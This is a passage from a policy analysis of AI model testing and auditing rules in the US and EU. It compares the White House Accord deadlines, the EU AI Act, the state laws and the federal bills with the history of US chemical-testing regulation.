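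*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who do the job badly. This auditor would also benefit from such rules, but the economic reasoning is sound. If one firm's three-week audit and another's three-month audit both satisfy the Accord, a developer has little reason to pay for the longer one.

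On December 3, 2026, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for the Accord's commitments, which Stan lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
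| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Setting dates is an improvement, and outsiders will soon know whether the companies met the first ones. But a company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the published commitments don't include releasing the auditor's report. The number of companies that have hired auditors by New Year therefore won't show how many audits get finished, just as the number of sponsored chemicals in the HPV Challenge didn't show how much of the promised data was delivered.

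The order of the deadlines is also a little odd. Companies have to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor who started immediately might have nothing to measure the company against. Auditors could helpfully use that month to tell companies what a checkable standard looks like, but they could then end up judging standards they had helped to write.

The auditor's job is unclear. The Accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls are working, but the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes hiring someone "to monitor model safety". Monitoring would be ongoing and require regular access to new models, while an assessment could be a single visit.

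Some auditors already offer repeated testing. Desai points to a joint service from the company AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents, and repeats the tests every quarter. Quarterly tests match the pace of AI development much better than an annual audit would, though a frontier developer can release several versions of a model in a quarter.

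The six companies may well choose rigorous auditors, since they have promised the president outside audits and a scandal would hurt all of them. But for now they also decide how rigorous the audits will be, and as of November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

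## Is AI testing becoming mandatory?

Testing is already mandatory in the European Union, where developers of the most powerful models have been legally required to evaluate them since August 2025, though they may run the tests themselves. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and New York will have similar rules from January 2027, but no federal US law requires testing or reporting. None of these laws requires developers to routinely give government testers unreleased models, so CAISI's voluntary agreements still go further in that respect.

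A law can require tests without public reports, or reports without letting anyone block a release:

| Law or proposal | Duty to test | Duty to report | Power to block or withdraw a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but in-house tests can be enough | Mainly to regulators | Yes | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | The developer must assess catastrophic risks but chooses the tests | Yes, publicly | No | In force since January 2026 |
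| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Yes, publicly | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus outside audits | Yes | None known | Approved in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Risk assessment and independent audits | Yes | In an emergency | Introduced July 2026 |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Yes | No published text in September 2026 |

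### Europe's duty to test

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". A model generally counts as one if training it took at least 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission's AI Office can add models below that threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four extra duties for developers of these models: evaluating the models, assessing and reducing their risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure.

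The EU AI Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has the legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. A chemical company that stayed out of the HPV Challenge, by contrast, had no duty to test unless EPA finished a test rule.

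Signatories must use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find suitable experts. The first exception is a kind of read-across. Industry objected that the requirement, even with these exceptions, went beyond the act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group working on this part of the code, said companies should not "grade their own homework".

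The code also covers large-scale manipulation, which OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 did not mention. As a signatory, OpenAI should have assessed this risk, but it can report to the AI Office without publishing the result. The code can therefore make testing more comprehensive without making it easier for the public to check.

Developers had these duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

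So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response.

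*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes those questions and an open letter from three advocacy groups. The groups wanted the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU can't yet verify properly.

The AI Office has few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times estimate of about 40 in the AI safety unit two months later. Either number is small for a law that covers every major developer selling in Europe, though there are few such developers.

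The same New York Times article says the act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act on the Hugging Face break-in. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Europe's mandate is therefore weakest for unreleased models, where voluntary testing also has its largest gap.

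### What the states require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework, assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe (roughly, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), and report serious incidents. California normally allows 15 days for an incident report, and New York allows 72 hours.

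Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found three models above the states' threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all from 2025) and about 15 more that only the EU rules would cover. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often don't reveal how much computing they used. A regulator that relied on outside estimates could miss some of the newest models.

California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluations in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York dropped its own version after fierce opposition. Developers in both states now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept mandatory audits in SB 315, which the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act count among existing state laws.

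California's law mainly adds to the voluntary system by making a developer legally liable for breaking its own published framework. This resembles EPA's consent agreements, except that an AI developer writes the terms itself and can revise them. It could weaken a rule it finds inconvenient, as several developers did with their promises to pause.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, and the EU could fine the same developer about $15 million. A state fine alone is unlikely to delay a major release, though a public case could damage the company's reputation.

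New York can't enforce its law until 2027. In California, the watchdog group compared the release of GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's own framework and accused the company of violating the state's law. The accusation is not a legal finding, but it would have been harder for an outsider to make if OpenAI had kept the framework private.

### Federal bills and the fight over state law

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, depending on the developer's size. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, says the government could also issue emergency orders restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could cost a developer up to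 $10 million a day.

The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify its order. This procedure is faster than the one for EPA's original test rules, but an imminent catastrophe is much harder to show than the possible risk that could justify a test rule. The government would probably need good evidence from audits or CAISI's tests before it could use the power.

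Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe ones, subject to court review. The negotiators had not decided who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models, which would make something like CAISI's agreements a legal requirement.

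Congress was not close to passing any of this. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills by September 17, but none had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers. Later that month, a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced an outline for another bipartisan safety bill. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

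Even without a testing law, the federal government has restricted AI models. On June 12 it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. The government can therefore act quickly when it thinks national security is at stake. But the order only limited who could use the models and did not require anyone to test them.

Meanwhile, Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws:

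- In 2025 Congress considered a 10-year ban on state AI laws, then dropped it.
- In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws in court, and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws.
- A House draft in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, proposed blocking state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
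- The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models, including the California, New York and Illinois laws.

The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the last proposal ties its ban on state rules to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal reporting requirements, the state laws would stay blocked and developers might have no reporting duty. One added sentence could fix this, so it is more a reason to amend the bill than to reject it.

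### The pressures that changed chemical law

Four pressures had built up before Congress amended TSCA in 2016: safety data were plainly missing, Europe had REACH, states were passing their own chemical laws, and large manufacturers wanted one national rule. AI now faces all four, though some are weaker.

Developers' reports have clear gaps, but nobody has counted untested models the way Environmental Defense counted untested chemicals. AI has instead had more dramatic incidents, which may persuade legislators faster than a count would.

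Congress can look to Europe's AI Act as an example of a foreign mandate, but the act is less demanding than REACH, which specified the data companies had to submit. The AI Act may also influence American law less than it seems to. CSIS argues that European and American rules developed together, with the same companies and experts advising on both. The states' threshold of 10²⁶ calculations comes from an executive order President Biden issued in 2023, before the EU act became law.

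The state laws are also fairly similar so far, which makes them easier for developers to comply with, but that could change. Illinois has added audits, and a Michigan bill would cover models that cost just over $5 million to train if the developer had spent more than $100 million on models in a year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act appeared within weeks of the Illinois bill's passage, which suggests that state action pushes Congress to act.

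Large developers want a single national rule. OpenAI called for licensing of frontier models in 2023, and Anthropic has proposed a transparency standard that could apply nationally. But industry opposition helped remove compulsory outside evaluations from state bills, and companies also opposed them in Europe. Developers' support therefore makes a federal reporting law more likely than a federal testing law. The national law that chemical companies got in 2016 also lacked a standard set of required tests.

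### Who would do the checking?

EPA lacked staff and usable legal powers, and an AI regulator could have the same problems. The main proposals differ in how much they would depend on such a regulator.

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that it suits a young field. Good tests change quickly, a law could lock in bad ones, and the Trump administration worries that regulation would help China catch up. Developers might also share less with an agency that could punish them than they now share with CAISI. Voluntary testing works while everyone cooperates, but if a developer refuses a harder test, the agency can only ask again, as EPA found in the children's program.

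Another approach rewards companies for accepting oversight. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) describes a plan in which the government certifies private bodies that set safety rules. Developers that join one get protection from some lawsuits. If the body loses its certification because of one member's failure, every member loses that protection. A California bill, SB 813, would similarly let licensed organizations grant legal benefits to the companies they verify.

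Only members get the reward, which reduces free-riding. But Thomas notes that AI companies tend to discount liability for a catastrophe, because the damages would bankrupt them anyway. Protection from such lawsuits would matter little to them, so the reward is weakest for the worst risks. A small agency might also hesitate to decertify a body if that would expose several of the country's largest companies to lawsuits at once.

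Thomas prefers an industry body that every frontier developer must join, supervised by a new federal agency. He bases this on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. He would give the role to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major developer except xAI. The Forum could require tests before release, fine members and suspend a model. It could make minor changes to the tests immediately, but the agency could reverse them.

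This plan deals well with a shortage of staff, because members' fees would pay for experts at market wages. FINRA's $1.3 billion budget is 130 times CAISI's, but it comes to only about $430,000 per member firm, while CAISI has about $2 million for each of the five developers it has agreements with. The plan deals less well with a shortage of power, because the Forum would have perhaps a dozen very influential members and might never punish one of them. Responsible Care never expelled a member for breaking its rules, whereas the nuclear industry's body could call on a strong regulator. Thomas recognizes the danger and wants independent directors and an agency willing to intervene, but a weak agency wouldn't be willing to.

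Specialists in AI auditing have supported mandatory audits before release. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes such audits, praised the FRONTIER Act's auditing provisions but asked for further improvements. A more ambitious version, known as regulatory markets, would have the government license private auditors and forbid any release without an auditor's approval. Thomas objects that a public body would have to run its own tests to know whether the auditors were doing their job.

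Someone must check the auditors, and an understaffed agency might do so rarely. EPA inspected the average pesticide laboratory only once every few decades. But a "no audit, no release" rule has an advantage over EPA's test rules, because it applies even if the agency doesn't act. A delay at EPA under TSCA meant that a chemical stayed on sale untested, whereas a delay under the audit rule would keep the model off the market and give the developer a strong reason to pay for more auditors. Europe's code gives up part of this advantage by excusing developers who can't find a suitable evaluator.
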